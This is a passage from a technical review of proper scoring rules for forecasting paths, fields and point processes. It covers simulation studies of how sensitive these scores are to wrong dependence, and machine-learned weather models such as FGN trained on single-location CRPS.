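| Variance 1% too high | 0.025 | 2.47 | 24.7 | infinite |
| Variance 50% too high | 36.1 | 3,607 | 36,066 | infinite |
| Drift of 3 left out | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Beyond about 182,000 steps, the log score penalizes a 1% error in the variance more than missing the drift. As the number of steps goes to infinity, the score no longer distinguishes a 1% error from a 50% error. No real system has the variance exactly right, so on a fine enough grid its log score mostly reflects how well it matches the path's smallest fluctuations.

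The drift error stays finite because both processes have the same noise. *Well-Posedness, Stability, and Sensitivities for Stochastic Delay Equations* (2018) gives the general bound, half the expected integral of the squared drift. The log score can therefore still work when all candidate models share one known noise process, but it may fail if the scorer also wants to elicit the noise. Fields have the same problem. *A parameterization of anisotropic Gaussian fields with penalized complexity priors* (2024) shows that, for one common class of random fields scaled to equal variance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the expected extra log loss) between any two different parameter settings is infinite.

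### Kernel scores and characteristic kernels

Kernel scores need no densities, because they compare sampled curves with the observed curve and with each other. A kernel k(x, y) measures how similar two curves are. It turns a distribution P into a function, m_P(x) = E k(X, x), the average similarity between x and a curve X drawn from P. Steinwart and Ziegel (2017), in *Strictly proper kernel scores and characteristic kernels on compact spaces*, show that a forecaster who believes Q and reports P expects an extra loss of

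½‖m_P − m_Q‖²,

where the bars denote a distance between functions that the kernel defines. The score is therefore strictly proper exactly when different distributions always have different functions m. A bounded kernel with this property is characteristic.

The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2), separates the two temperature forecasts. Here ‖x − y‖² is the squared difference between two curves, averaged over the day, with temperature measured in standard deviations. Hayati and colleagues derive a formula for Gaussian distributions that can be used to calculate the expected losses. A forecaster who believes that the temperature will stay constant expects a loss of 0.211 if she reports that belief and 0.254 if she reports that the hourly temperatures are independent.

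With the same kernel, the extra loss for Brownian motion stays finite however fine the grid. In the limit, it is 0.0000017 for a variance 1% too high, 0.0034 for a variance 50% too high, and 0.384 for the missing drift. This ranking is more sensible, but the 1% error now adds so little loss that a scorer would need hundreds of thousands of observed paths to detect it reliably.

Whether a characteristic kernel exists depends on the space of possible outcomes. The easiest case is a compact space, which is roughly one that a finite number of balls can cover, however small the balls are. Temperature curves with fixed limits on their height and slope form such a space. Steinwart and Ziegel prove that a compact space has a continuous characteristic kernel if and only if it is metrizable, meaning that a distance can define which points are close together. Sets of curves without limits on height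 and slope are usually not compact.

Hayati and colleagues proved in 2020 that a continuous characteristic kernel exists on any Hilbert space in which a countable set of functions can approximate all the others. *Characteristic kernels on Hilbert spaces, Banach spaces, and on sets of measures* (Ziegel, Ginsbourger and Dümbgen, 2022) credits Wynne and Duncan with showing that the ordinary Gaussian kernel is characteristic, and gives a shorter proof of a stronger result. If two distributions had the same function m, they would agree on the first n coordinates of the curve for every n, and so be the same distribution. *Conditional Distribution Estimation for Functional Responses with Random Forests* (2026) uses the energy score to evaluate forecasts of whole functions, and notes that it is also strictly proper on these spaces for distributions whose average distance from zero is finite.

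Banach spaces have distances but not necessarily angles, and not every distance on them gives a valid kernel. Someone who cares about peaks might measure the distance between two continuous curves by their largest gap. Ziegel and colleagues recall that putting this distance into the Gaussian formula, or any mixture of Gaussian formulas, does not produce a valid kernel, so the argument for propriety fails. They instead build valid kernels from a weaker distance derived from a Gaussian distribution, or from distances that satisfy a condition called strong negative type. A simpler option for continuous curves is to use the average squared difference. Two different continuous curves always differ in that distance, so the Gaussian kernel still distinguishes all distributions.

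Despite these results, very different forecasts can get nearly equal scores. Steinwart and Ziegel prove that, for any characteristic kernel on an infinite space, two distributions with no overlap can have an arbitrarily small kernel distance. Such pairs exist close to every distribution. Many kernel scores effectively break the difference between two distributions into infinitely many patterns and give each a positive weight, but the weights shrink towards zero, so differences in the finest patterns barely affect the score. The two Brownian motions, for example, are mutually singular but only 0.0000017 apart.

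### Signature scores for paths

The Gaussian kernel compares two paths at matching times. A forecaster may care more about the order of events, or may have records with different lengths and irregular gaps. *Proper Scoring Rules, Gradients, Divergences, and Entropies for Paths and Time Series* (Bonnier and Oberhauser, 2021) builds scores for such cases from a path's signature.

They first join the readings with straight lines, so that every record becomes a continuous path, whatever its measurement times. They then compute the signature, an infinite list of integrals. The first level contains the total change in each coordinate. The second contains, for every ordered pair of coordinates i and j, the integral

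∫∫_{s<t} dx_i(s) dx_j(t),

which accumulates movement in j that comes after movement in i. Higher levels do the same for longer sequences of coordinates.

Suppose quantities A and B each rise by 1. If A rises first, the second-level term for (A, B) is 1 and the term for (B, A) is 0. If B rises first, the values swap. If they rise together at a steady rate, both terms are 1/2. A forecaster who thinks A-first and B-first are equally likely also expects 1/2 for both terms, so the second level cannot distinguish her belief from a steady joint rise. The third level can, because its term for (A, A, B) averages 1/4 under her belief and is 1/6 for the steady rise.

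The signature does not depend on how fast the path moves, where it starts, or any detour that it exactly retraces. Bonnier and Oberhauser add time as an extra coordinate when timing matters. The scorer can also add an initial point at zero to every path if the starting value matters.

The simplest signature score is the squared distance between the observed path's signature and the average signature under the forecast. It is proper because an average minimises expected squared distance, but it is strictly proper only if the average signature determines the distribution. The average signature does not do so for geometric Brownian motion, a standard model of share prices, but Bonnier and Oberhauser explain that using a normalised signature solves this problem.

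Their main proposal replaces subtraction with an operation that corresponds to retracing one path backwards and then following the other. The loss is smallest when the result amounts to no movement. The scorer finds the summary m that minimises the expected loss under the reported distribution, then scores the forecaster by the loss of m on the observed path. An honest report gives the best m under the forecaster's own belief, so the rule is proper, though their general theorem does not prove that it is strictly proper. Unlike the squared distance, this loss is compatible with joining paths together, so attaching a known first stretch to the forecast leaves the remaining uncertainty unchanged.

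Most applications use the squared-distance version as a kernel score whose kernel is the inner product of two signatures. In *Non-adversarial training of Neural SDEs with signature kernel scores*, Issa, Horvath and colleagues (2023) compute this kernel by solving a differential equation, which avoids listing the signatures' infinitely many terms. They prove that the score is strictly proper for distributions on any compact set of paths that have finite length and one coordinate, usually time, that never reverses direction. They use it to train neural SDEs, which are random differential equations with neural networks as coefficients. The exact paths of these equations typically have infinite length and can take arbitrarily large values, so the theorem covers them only after the software has joined finitely many readings with straight lines, and only if the values are bounded.

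Recent work has applied the score outside finance. *HyperNSDE* (2026) uses it to train a generator of patients' clinical trajectories. Dodson and Dutta (2025), in *Signature Kernel Scoring Rule*, use it to train a small weather model and to compare existing ones. For wind speed outside the tropics, the machine-learning model FuXi's score improved relative to a conventional forecast's as the paths grew longer, although its errors at individual times were worse at later lead times. Dodson and Dutta infer that FuXi's paths behaved more realistically. The comparison shows that the path score and the errors at individual times disagree, but it can't show which is right because the true distribution is unknown.

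In *Signature-Kernel Based Evaluation Metrics for Robust Probabilistic and Tail-Event Forecasting*, Redhead, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested scores on data whose true distribution they knew. When they removed all correlation over time from a correct forecast, the CRPS and the energy score, which they averaged over time steps, did not change. The signature measure has a strict guarantee, but it barely distinguished the false forecast from the true one. It rose to 1.06 times its value for the true distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.06 across five runs.

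### Earthquakes, fires and other scattered points

Some outcomes are sets of points whose number is not known in advance, such as the times and places of next year's earthquakes. *Using scoring functions to evaluate point process forecasts* (Brehmer, Gneiting and colleagues, 2021) evaluates forecasts of such sets by adding a score for the number of points to a score for their locations given that number. The sum is strictly proper if both scores are.

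The log score often survives here, because a Poisson process, which scatters points independently, can stand in for the missing volume. If the forecast is itself a Poisson process with rate λ(y) at location y, the log score is

−Σ log λ(y_i) + ∫ λ(y) dy.

Suppose a forecaster expects two earthquakes on average but reports twenty, with the same map of relative risk. Her expected loss rises by 13.4 under the logarithmic score, but does not rise under the Hyvärinen score, which depends only on the slopes of the log density. The Hyvärinen score is convenient for models whose densities are known only up to a constant, but it ignores that constant, which here contains the information about how many earthquakes to expect.

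Brehmer and colleagues also give strictly proper scores for the intensity, meaning the expected number of points in each region. These scores are easier to compute but don't measure clustering, so a forecaster who reports the right intensity gets the same score even if it treats aftershocks as independent of the main shock. When a system forecasts events one after another in a fixed period, the number of events is random, so dividing the total score by that number can remove the incentive to report honestly.

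### What a finite grid leaves unscored

A process is a collection of joint distributions, one for every finite set of times. *Kullback-Leibler and Renyi divergences in reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (2022) restates Kolmogorov's theorem that any consistent collection of such distributions defines a process. Readings taken on a fixed grid of times test only the joint distributions at those times.

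Suppose a thermometer records the temperature every hour. One system forecasts Brownian motion with a variance of 1 per hour. Another forecasts the same joint distribution for the hourly readings but joins them with straight lines. Any score that depends only on the readings is the same for both. But if two successive readings are equal, the first system gives a 13.5% chance that the temperature rose more than one degree above them in between, and the second gives a 0% chance. Signature scores are also the same for both, because they are computed after joining the readings with straight lines.

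For a real system, a strictly proper path score makes the true joint distribution of the recorded values the only best report, provided that the distribution meets the theorem's conditions and the assumptions behind propriety hold. The score does not reward honesty about what happens between readings. Practical shortcuts can weaken it further. If the software keeps only the first few levels of the signature, forecasts that agree on those levels tie. If the software scores separate windows of fifteen steps, the score does not directly test dependence over longer periods.

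A scorer can close much of the gap by drawing the reading times at random after the system has committed to its forecast. If the draw can produce any number of reading times, anywhere in the day, then for continuous paths only the true distribution over whole paths minimises the expected score. The instrument must be able to take a reading at any time drawn, so a satellite that passes over only at noon wouldn't work.

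## Simulations that test whether scores detect wrong dependence

A strictly proper score may penalise a false report only slightly, as the signature measure did in Redhead and colleagues' test. Whether such a small penalty matters in practice depends on how much the scores vary between outcomes and how many outcomes there are.

Nobody knows the true distribution behind real data, so researchers use simulations to study a score's sensitivity. They choose a distribution as the truth and make a distorted copy, for instance by leaving out a correlation. They then draw outcomes from the true distribution, score both forecasts on those outcomes, and compare the average scores. A more sensitive score reliably ranks the true forecast above the distorted one with fewer outcomes.

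### Two correlated variables

The energy score's reputation for insensitivity comes from a study by Pinson and Tastu (2013). They forecast two normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and recorded the percentage by which a wrong correlation raised the average score. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (Alexander, Coulon and colleagues, 2021) reports that even treating two perfectly correlated variables as independent raised the energy score by only 7%. (The expected score rises from 0.798 to 0.857.) Pinson and Tastu concluded that the energy score is sensitive to errors in the mean but hardly to errors in correlation, and many practitioners became wary of it.

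Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, repeated the study on a finer grid of correlations, with 512 outcomes for each comparison and 16,384 samples for each forecast. They found the same small percentages. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast correlation was 0.3, the energy score rose by 5% and the variogram score by about 25%. The Dawid–Sebastiani score, which uses only a forecast's means and covariances, rose by about 175%.

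But Ziel and Berk argue that percentages are the wrong measure, because adding 10 to every energy score would shrink them almost to nothing without changing which forecast scores best. They instead used the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference between two forecasts' scores by its standard error. A result above 2 would rarely arise by chance.

When the variables were truly independent, this statistic reached about 4 under the energy score once the forecast correlation was at least 0.4 or at most −0.5. The corresponding thresholds were 0.4 and −0.4 for the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which is equivalent to the log score for normal distributions, and 0.6 and −0.5 for the variogram score. By this measure, the energy score was nearly as sensitive as the best available score.

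Another of their simulations shows why strict propriety matters. Suppose someone showers once each morning, at 6, 7 or 8 o'clock with equal probability, and each shower causes a peak in electricity use. A false forecast gives each hour an independent one-in-three chance of a peak. Its marginal distributions are right, but it predicts no shower on 30% of mornings and three showers on 4%. With 32 outcomes, the energy score clearly separated the truth from this forecast and six other false ones. The variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores each failed to separate the truth from at least one of the seven. The Dawid–Sebastiani score, for example, cannot distinguish the truth from a normal distribution with the same means and covariances.

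The energy score needed many samples to do this. Its test statistic against the independent-showers forecast may still have been below its maximum at 16,384 samples. Ziel and Berk note that published weather studies had used as few as 8, 19 or 51 samples.

### Models fitted to financial data

To test the scores on a more realistic truth than two normal variables, Alexander and colleagues fitted eight forecasting models to daily exchange rates, US interest rates and commodity indices, with eight variables in each data set. They treated each model in turn as the truth, drew 5,000 outcomes for the next day from its forecast, and scored all eight models on them. They repeated this at quarterly intervals in the data, on 50 to 82 dates for each data set.

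One measure in the simulations was how often a wrong model scored better than the true model on a single outcome. When the true model had changing correlations, this happened on 31–32% of outcomes under the variogram score with exponent 0.5, 39–42% under the energy score and the variogram score with exponent 1, and 50–54% under the variogram score with exponent 2.

A score is not necessarily faulty if it often ranks a wrong forecast above the correct one. If the chance of rain is 0.7, a forecaster who reports 0.9 gets a better Brier score than an honest one on rainy days, which are 70% of the total. Her expected score is still worse (0.25 against 0.21, where lower is better) because she scores much worse on dry days.

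Averages over many outcomes are therefore more informative. In the exchange-rate example that Alexander and colleagues describe in detail, the energy score and the variogram scores with exponents 0.5 and 1 nearly always ranked the true model first with 5,000 outcomes, but were much less reliable with 100. One wrong model differed from the true one only in holding the correlations constant over time. On many dates, it scored better than the true model in at least a quarter of the 100-outcome samples, even under the two variogram scores.

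The results for exponent 2 support Ziel and Berk's objection to percentages. With this exponent, the models' average scores were 78 times the truth's, compared with 1.23 times under the energy score. A few extreme outcomes produced much of that gap, and the exponent-2 score still selected wrong models more often than any other score in the study.

Alexander and colleagues recommend the variogram score with exponent 0.5, whereas Ziel and Berk favour the energy score. They disagree partly because they tested different things. Six of the eight financial models use the same type of formula for dependence and differ mainly in their marginal distributions and in how much past data they use. The financial study is therefore better evidence of how well scores detect wrong forecasts in general than of how well they detect wrong dependence.

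### Power against 19 kinds of error

Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, tested one kind of error at a time and varied the number of variables. They measured statistical power, the probability that a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the error. Let Δ be the false forecast's score minus the true forecast's score on one outcome, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average of Δ over n outcomes is approximately normal with standard deviation σ/√n, so

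power = Φ(√n · μ/σ − 1.645),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If μ is 0, the power is 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate. Power of 80% requires about 6.2(σ/μ)² outcomes.

Because the forecasts consist of samples, power also depends on the number of samples, m, and on the number of variables, d. A score's region of reliability at the 80% level is the set of combinations of d, n and m for which its power is at least 80%. Outside that region, failing to find a difference between two forecasts is little evidence that there is none.

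Marcotte and colleagues tested five scores against 11 errors in the marginal distributions, six in the correlations, and two in the number of peaks. They set the size of each error so that the log score, which is the most powerful test when densities are available, had 80% power with 30 outcomes. The table gives the power of the other four scores for some of these errors. Each entry is the best power over all sample sizes, averaged over dimensions from 16 to 4,096. The researchers computed the CRPS and the energy score in two ways, and each entry for these scores is the better of the two results.

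| Error in the forecast | CRPS | Energy | Variogram | Dawid–Sebastiani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong mean for every variable | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Missing correlation between all pairs | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| False correlation between all pairs | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Missing correlation within separate pairs | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Missing skewness | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
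| One peak instead of two | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

All four scores usually missed skewness and the wrong number of peaks. Only the Dawid–Sebastiani score reached 50% for any correlation error, and it had an advantage because the data in those tests were normal.

Power generally fell with more variables and rose with more samples. When the forecast omitted a correlation between all pairs of variables, the energy score had at least 50% power only with 16 variables and 8,192 or more samples. It had at least 20% power with up to 64 variables and 512 or more samples. The variogram score depended less on the number of samples and had at least 20% power with up to 128 variables. The Dawid–Sebastiani score, which requires more samples than variables, reached 80% power only with 32 variables and 16,384 samples. The energy and variogram scores would have needed hundreds or thousands of outcomes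 to match the log score's power with 30.

A score with low power in the high-dimensional tests might still detect a strong missing correlation, because Marcotte and colleagues made the errors smaller as they added variables. They used a missing correlation of 0.21 with 16 variables but only 0.0012 with 4,096, to keep the log score's power at 80%. With 16 variables, every score except the CRPS approached 100% power as the missing correlation grew.

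They also tried larger and more realistic errors. They fitted a model to records of solar power, treated it as the truth, and made a wrong forecast by removing all dependence between the variables. They did the same with records of air pollution and electricity use. Each data set had roughly 9,000 to 13,000 variables, and each forecast had about 100 samples. The solar test used 30 outcomes. In all three cases, the log score had practically 100% power and the CRPS had 5%. The energy score had almost 100% power on the solar data, 34% on air pollution and 35% on electricity use, while the variogram score had 99%, 30% and 71%. These figures are somewhat too high because the researchers reused samples.

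In the solar case, the error would have cost an operator 2.3% of profit. A forecast without dependence does not reflect that plants in one region tend to lose sunshine together, so the operator may rely on too many plants in the same place.

Published comparisons of forecasting models often use even less data. Marcotte and colleagues found that studies using the electricity data typically evaluated models on seven outcomes, although the data set has 5,790 time points.

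### How a small penalty weakens the incentive

An AI system in training learns from its losses on particular outcomes, so the penalty for a false correlation has to be large relative to the noise in those losses.

Suppose two normal variables are independent, but a system reports a correlation of 0.4. This error raises its expected energy score from 0.886 to 0.891. The penalty of 0.005 is less than a fifth of the typical fluctuation, from one outcome to the next, in the difference between the false and true reports' scores. By the power formula, the scorer needs roughly 200 outcomes to detect the error with 80% power, which agrees with Ziel and Berk's results. After 30 outcomes, the false report has the better average score about one time in six.

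Smaller errors are much harder to detect because the penalty shrinks with the square of the error, while the noise shrinks only in proportion to it. If the system reports a correlation of 0.1, the penalty is about 0.0003, and detecting the error with 80% power requires about 3,000 outcomes. After 30 outcomes, the false report still has the better score about 40% of the time, so the training signal is little better than chance. Even the log score needs about 2,500 outcomes to detect this error, so most of the difficulty comes from the lack of data.

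With many variables, the choice of score can matter much more. In Marcotte and colleagues' tests, the log score reached 80% power with 30 outcomes. A score with 20% power at 30 outcomes would need about 290 to reach 80%, and a score with 10% power would need about 1,400. The log score can be used to avoid needing these extra outcomes if a system reports probabilities one step at a time, but usually not if it can only produce samples.

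If a dependence exists only in a situation that makes up 1% of the training data, all these numbers are 100 times larger. A system could then train on tens of thousands of outcomes and still get almost no signal to correct its report for that situation.

A small penalty is also easy to outweigh. The energy score's penalty for reporting independence when the true correlation is 0.4 is the same 0.005, so a system that would gain more than that by hiding the correlation has an incentive to hide it.

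### More sensitive scores and their costs

Ziel and Berk proposed scoring the dependence separately from the marginal distributions. They convert each variable to its percentile, so a temperature at the 90th percentile becomes 0.9. For continuous variables, the joint distribution of these percentiles, called the copula, contains all the dependence and nothing about the marginal distributions. They score the copula with, for example, the energy score, and multiply the average result by the average CRPS. They multiply because the CRPS may be in units such as degrees or kilowatt-hours, while the copula score has no unit.

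Ziel and Berk present this product as strictly proper if both of its parts are, which is true when the two expected scores are multiplied. A product taken outcome by outcome would not be strictly proper, because outcomes with a high copula score would count for more in the CRPS and a forecaster could gain by distorting her marginal distributions. Ziel and Berk's estimator corrects for this by subtracting the covariance between the two scores.

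A more serious problem is that converting an outcome to its percentile requires the true marginal distribution, which nobody knows. If the scorer uses the forecast's marginal distributions instead, a forecaster who exaggerates the variance moves the observed percentiles towards the middle. A false forecast can then get a better copula score than the true one. Ziel and Berk therefore rank the percentiles across the whole evaluation period, but this makes the score for one outcome depend on all the others.

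The separate score also did not improve sensitivity overall. In a test with two normal variables and 256 outcomes, Ziel and Berk chose six errors that the log score penalises equally. The average test statistics ranged from about 3 to 8 for the ordinary energy score, and from about 2 to 5 for the product of the CRPS and the copula energy score.

Pic and colleagues suggest a more flexible approach, in which the scorer transforms the forecast and the outcome in the same way before scoring them. For the hospital's two power lines, the scorer could count how many fail. If the lines always fail together, a forecaster who reports independence gives a probability of 0.09 instead of 0.30 to both failing. Her expected Brier score for that event rises from 0.21 to 0.25. Separate scores for the two lines would not change. For rainfall, the transformation could be the total over a river basin or the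 fraction of places above a flood threshold.

A transformed score is proper but usually not strictly proper, because the transformation discards information. The scorer also has to know in advance which features matter. This is a significant drawback if the purpose is to elicit a whole model, including dependence the scorer has not thought of.

Pic and colleagues tested scores on simulated fields with 400 grid points and 500 outcomes. The false forecasts had the right marginal distributions, but their correlations faded too quickly or too slowly with distance, or their fields were too rough or too smooth. The ordinary energy score did not significantly detect the errors in smoothness. The sum of energy scores over small square patches detected every error at every patch size they tried. A score based on differences among four adjacent points was more sensitive than the variogram score. Local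 scores worked well because most of the dependence in these fields was between nearby points, and distant pairs mainly added noise.

Local scores cannot detect errors in long-range dependence. Two forecasts that are identical within every patch get the same patch score, even if they differ completely on whether storms in distant regions occur together.

The variogram score can also keep all pairs but give more weight to nearby ones. Pic and colleagues tried this on fields whose correlations extended further in one direction than in another. Weights matched to the true directional pattern made the score no more sensitive than weights based only on distance. A score designed to compare directions detected errors in the correlations more clearly, but only for some choices of the distance between points.

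Adding scores can cover more kinds of error. Marcotte and colleagues suggest combining the CRPS with the variogram score, since each tended to have high power where the other had low power. But neither detected a wrong number of peaks, so their sum probably wouldn't either. Each term in the sum also involves at most two variables, so the sum cannot detect the relationship among the three coins in the earlier example.

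Including the energy score makes such a sum strictly proper. But if an error affects only the energy score, adding the other scores does not increase the penalty for it.

The scorer must also choose the weights, and their effect depends on the units. Recording heights in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the CRPS by 100 and the variogram score with exponent 1 by 10,000, so a change of units alone can leave the CRPS with almost no influence on the total.

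An evaluator can report several scores side by side, as Pic and colleagues recommend, instead of adding them, to show which features of a forecast are wrong. The more comparisons she makes, the more likely she is to find a difference that is due only to chance. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64%.

Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, address this problem for comparisons across many variables, places and forecast horizons. They construct confidence bands that contain all the true values at once with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The bands must be wider to do this, which makes real differences harder to establish.

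In one example, they compared joint forecasts of US economic growth, inflation and interest rates from two models. Allowing for dependence between successive outcomes roughly doubled the width of the ordinary confidence intervals, and the simultaneous bands were considerably wider than that. The model with changing parameters had a better average score at every horizon, with a 15% improvement at the first, but the simultaneous bands showed an improvement only up to the third quarter.

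## Weather models trained on scores for single locations

Google DeepMind trained a weather model only on scores for single locations, and its forecasts contain realistic storms and regional patterns. One might expect such a model to get spatial patterns wrong, because scores for single variables do not penalise wrong dependence between variables. Even scores for joint distributions often penalise it only weakly.

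*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes the model FGN (functional generative network). FGN takes two successive states of the global atmosphere and forecasts the state six hours later. Each forecast contains about 87 million numbers, which give temperature, wind, humidity and other variables at points roughly 28 km apart. FGN uses each forecast as input for the next, repeating this step until the forecasts cover 15 days.

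### How FGN makes and scores its samples

FGN gets its randomness from a vector of 32 numbers, which it draws from a normal distribution at each step. The network uses the vector to rescale and shift the signals in its layers in the same way everywhere on the globe. Each vector produces one possible state of the whole atmosphere.

In training, the network produces two samples from the same starting conditions, using two independent noise vectors. For each variable at each location and height, the software then computes the fair CRPS,

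½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y| − |x₁ − x₂|),

where x₁ and x₂ are the samples and y is the recorded value. If the samples are 12 and 16 degrees, the loss is 0 when the temperature turns out to be 15, and 3 when it turns out to be 19. In general, the loss is 0 if the outcome lies between the samples and is otherwise the distance to the nearer one. A network can't exploit this by making its forecasts very wide, because two independent draws from a wide distribution often land far from the outcome on the same side.

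Meteorologists call this unbiased estimate "fair". The ordinary formula for two samples subtracts only ¼|x₁ − x₂|, which rewards spread too little and would train the network to be overconfident. Training can't lower the loss by correlating the two samples, because the software draws their noise vectors independently.

The total loss is a weighted average of these single-value losses, and no term compares one location with another.

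The noise vector represents uncertainty about the weather. Alet and colleagues represented uncertainty about the model itself by training four networks from different random starting points. Each network produces 14 of the 56 forecasts in an ensemble, running each one for the full 15 days.

### Results against GenCast

Alet and colleagues compared FGN with GenCast, an earlier DeepMind model that had outperformed the leading physics-based ensemble. GenCast is a diffusion model, which refines random noise into a complete weather map over repeated passes. Its training objective covers the joint distribution of the whole next state, so the comparison is between training on marginal distributions and training on a joint one.

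On weather from 2023, FGN had a better CRPS for 99.9% of targets (combinations of variable, height and lead time). The average improvement was 6.5%. FGN's spread also closely matched the size of its errors, as it should in a well-calibrated ensemble.

To test joint structure, the researchers averaged the forecasts over regions of 120 to 3,828 km and computed the CRPS of the regional averages. This can detect wrong dependence between locations. For example, suppose a warm front has a 50% chance of arriving tomorrow, and two towns will both be 20 degrees if it arrives and both 10 degrees if it doesn't. The table gives the expected CRPS of three forecasts.

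| Forecast | Each town | Average of the two towns |
|---|---|---|
| Both warm or both cold | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Towns independent | 2.5 | 3.125 |
| One warm, the other cold | 2.5 | 5 |

FGN scored 8.7% better than GenCast on regional averages and 7.5% better on regional maxima. It also scored 4.8% better on wind speed, which depends on two wind components that the model forecasts separately, and 7.8% better on a difference between two heights in the atmosphere.

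Better forecasts for each location also tend to improve regional forecasts, so some of these gains may not come from capturing the dependence between locations. Shuffling FGN's samples separately at each location would be a sharper test, because it would preserve every single-location forecast but destroy the dependence. The resulting rise in the regional scores would show how much the dependence had contributed.

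Power spectra, which measure how much a field varies at each spatial scale, provide more direct evidence. FGN's spectra generally matched those of the real atmosphere in forecasts up to 15 days ahead. If it had drawn the value at each location independently, its maps would have looked like static.

Cyclones are a harder test because a forecast must put each storm in one place rather than spread it across every possible place. Tracking software located the storms in the forecast fields. At lead times of three to five and a half days, FGN's average track was about as accurate as GenCast's with one day less lead time. Some of this advantage came from FGN's six-hour steps, which make storms easier to track than GenCast's twelve-hour steps. With twelve-hour steps, FGN still had smaller errors than GenCast at lead times of two days or more.

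The paper also reports several faults. Some humidity maps contain a faint honeycomb pattern that matches the mesh on which the network does its calculations. Some smoother variables have too much variation at wavelengths around 100 km. One training run produced a network whose forecasts sometimes became unstable, and the researchers replaced that network after noticing abnormal spectra in the validation data.

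### Where the dependence comes from

The loss for a single step does not measure dependence, so it cannot explain FGN's joint structure. Alet and colleagues suggest that the structure comes from the architecture.

All the randomness in the 87 million outputs of one step comes from 32 numbers, so the outputs can't all vary independently, but the dependence between them may still be wrong. In the two-town example, a network with one random number could make both towns warm when the number is positive. Another network could make one town warm when the number is positive and the other warm when it is negative, and it would have the same loss.

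FGN's architecture makes the first solution more likely because it applies the same operations and the same noise vector everywhere. Neighbouring places usually have similar weather, so a given noise vector will tend to change their forecasts in similar ways. The data also make this solution more likely, because when a front's arrival time is uncertain, the network can learn to represent an early arrival once and let it affect every town on the front's path. Alet and colleagues speculate that modelling such relationships is the easiest way for FGN to get all the single-location forecasts right.

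FGN may also learn some correct dependence from the last stage of training, in which it forecasts up to eight successive steps and the loss covers all of them. Winds carry heat and moisture between places, so an unrealistic combination of wind and temperature at one step can worsen the single-location forecasts at the next. The later losses therefore indirectly reward some correct dependence in the earlier forecasts.

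The researchers trained a version of FGN on single steps only, to remove this indirect reward. They also matched its size and twelve-hour steps to GenCast's, and used one network instead of four. The table compares three versions of FGN with GenCast on single-location CRPS.

| Version of FGN | Targets on which it matched or beat GenCast | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| GenCast's size, one network, single-step training | 91% | 2.7% |
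| The same, with training on up to eight steps | 99.8% | 4% |
| Full FGN | 99.9% | 6.5% |

The single-step version also generally beat GenCast on the tests of joint structure, so FGN can learn realistic dependence without the indirect reward. Multi-step training did make long forecasts more reliable. About 0.1% of the single-step version's forecasts broke down by day 15, and the researchers found no such failures after multi-step training.

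These experiments support the architectural explanation mainly by ruling out other explanations, because they did not vary the number of noise values or how the noise enters the network. The honeycomb pattern is more direct evidence that the architecture shapes the dependence. Alet and colleagues suspect that 32 numbers may constrain the outputs slightly too much and create false local correlations.

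Methods without a shared network can easily lose the dependence between sites. *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2026) reports on wind-speed forecasts that were statistically corrected at each site separately and then combined as if the sites were independent. These forecasts had a better energy score than the uncorrected ensemble but a worse variogram score.

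FGN's success is therefore evidence about how a particular kind of network generalises from weather data, but it does not show that the CRPS rewards honesty about dependence. FGN has no apparent incentive to misreport dependence, and its architecture makes this difficult because a shared noise vector ties together its forecasts for different locations. A system that answers a separate question about each town lacks this shared vector.

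### Training on joint scores instead

If single-location scores leave the architecture to determine dependence between locations, training on a joint score might produce a better model. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, tested this at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They trained the same network with three losses: a version of the CRPS, the energy score of the whole global field, and a "graph" energy score. The graph score applies the energy score to each grid point together with its 16 nearest neighbours. It can miss long-range dependence, so they added a small amount of the global energy score to make the total strictly proper for each field.

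The three models had similar skill, and the researchers saw no noticeable difference outside the tropics. In the tropics, the model trained on the graph score did best, and the one trained on the global energy score did somewhat worse than the other two. The ranking stayed the same when they evaluated the models with the energy scores instead of the CRPS.

A second set of twelve experiments examined spatial detail. Neither the ordinary CRPS nor the global energy score controlled small-scale variation well, although the energy score is strictly proper for the whole field. Losses that treated spatial scales separately did much better. One method splits the forecast and the outcome into coarse and fine components by smoothing both to varying degrees, then applies the CRPS to each component. Because a smoothed value combines many locations, this loss rewards forecasts for getting some of the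 dependence between locations right. Lang and colleagues found that the weights on different scales and variables could matter as much as how the scales were separated.

The experiments used small models, a coarse grid and short training runs, so the results may not hold for the largest systems. Every loss was also computed separately for each variable and time step, so even the energy score of a whole temperature field doesn't directly reward a model for correctly relating temperature to humidity, or today's weather to tomorrow's.

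In *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026) at the chip company NVIDIA also compared training methods on a common network design. They trained one version with the CRPS and two with methods that target the joint distribution. The CRPS version uses 3,328 noise values, compared with 32 in FGN. To encourage realistic spatial patterns, they added a CRPS term for the strength of variation at each spatial scale. They found that this term kept training stable without restricting the noise to a few dimensions, which suggests that a suitable loss can partly replace the restriction built into FGN's architecture.

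All three versions beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for most variables. Stochastic interpolants, one of the joint methods, did best against GenCast in the first week. The CRPS version was worse than GenCast for the first two days but better around days 8 to 10. It took 3.3 seconds per forecast step, compared with about 90 for the other two. These comparisons measure accuracy at single locations, so they don't show which training method most accurately captures the dependence between locations.

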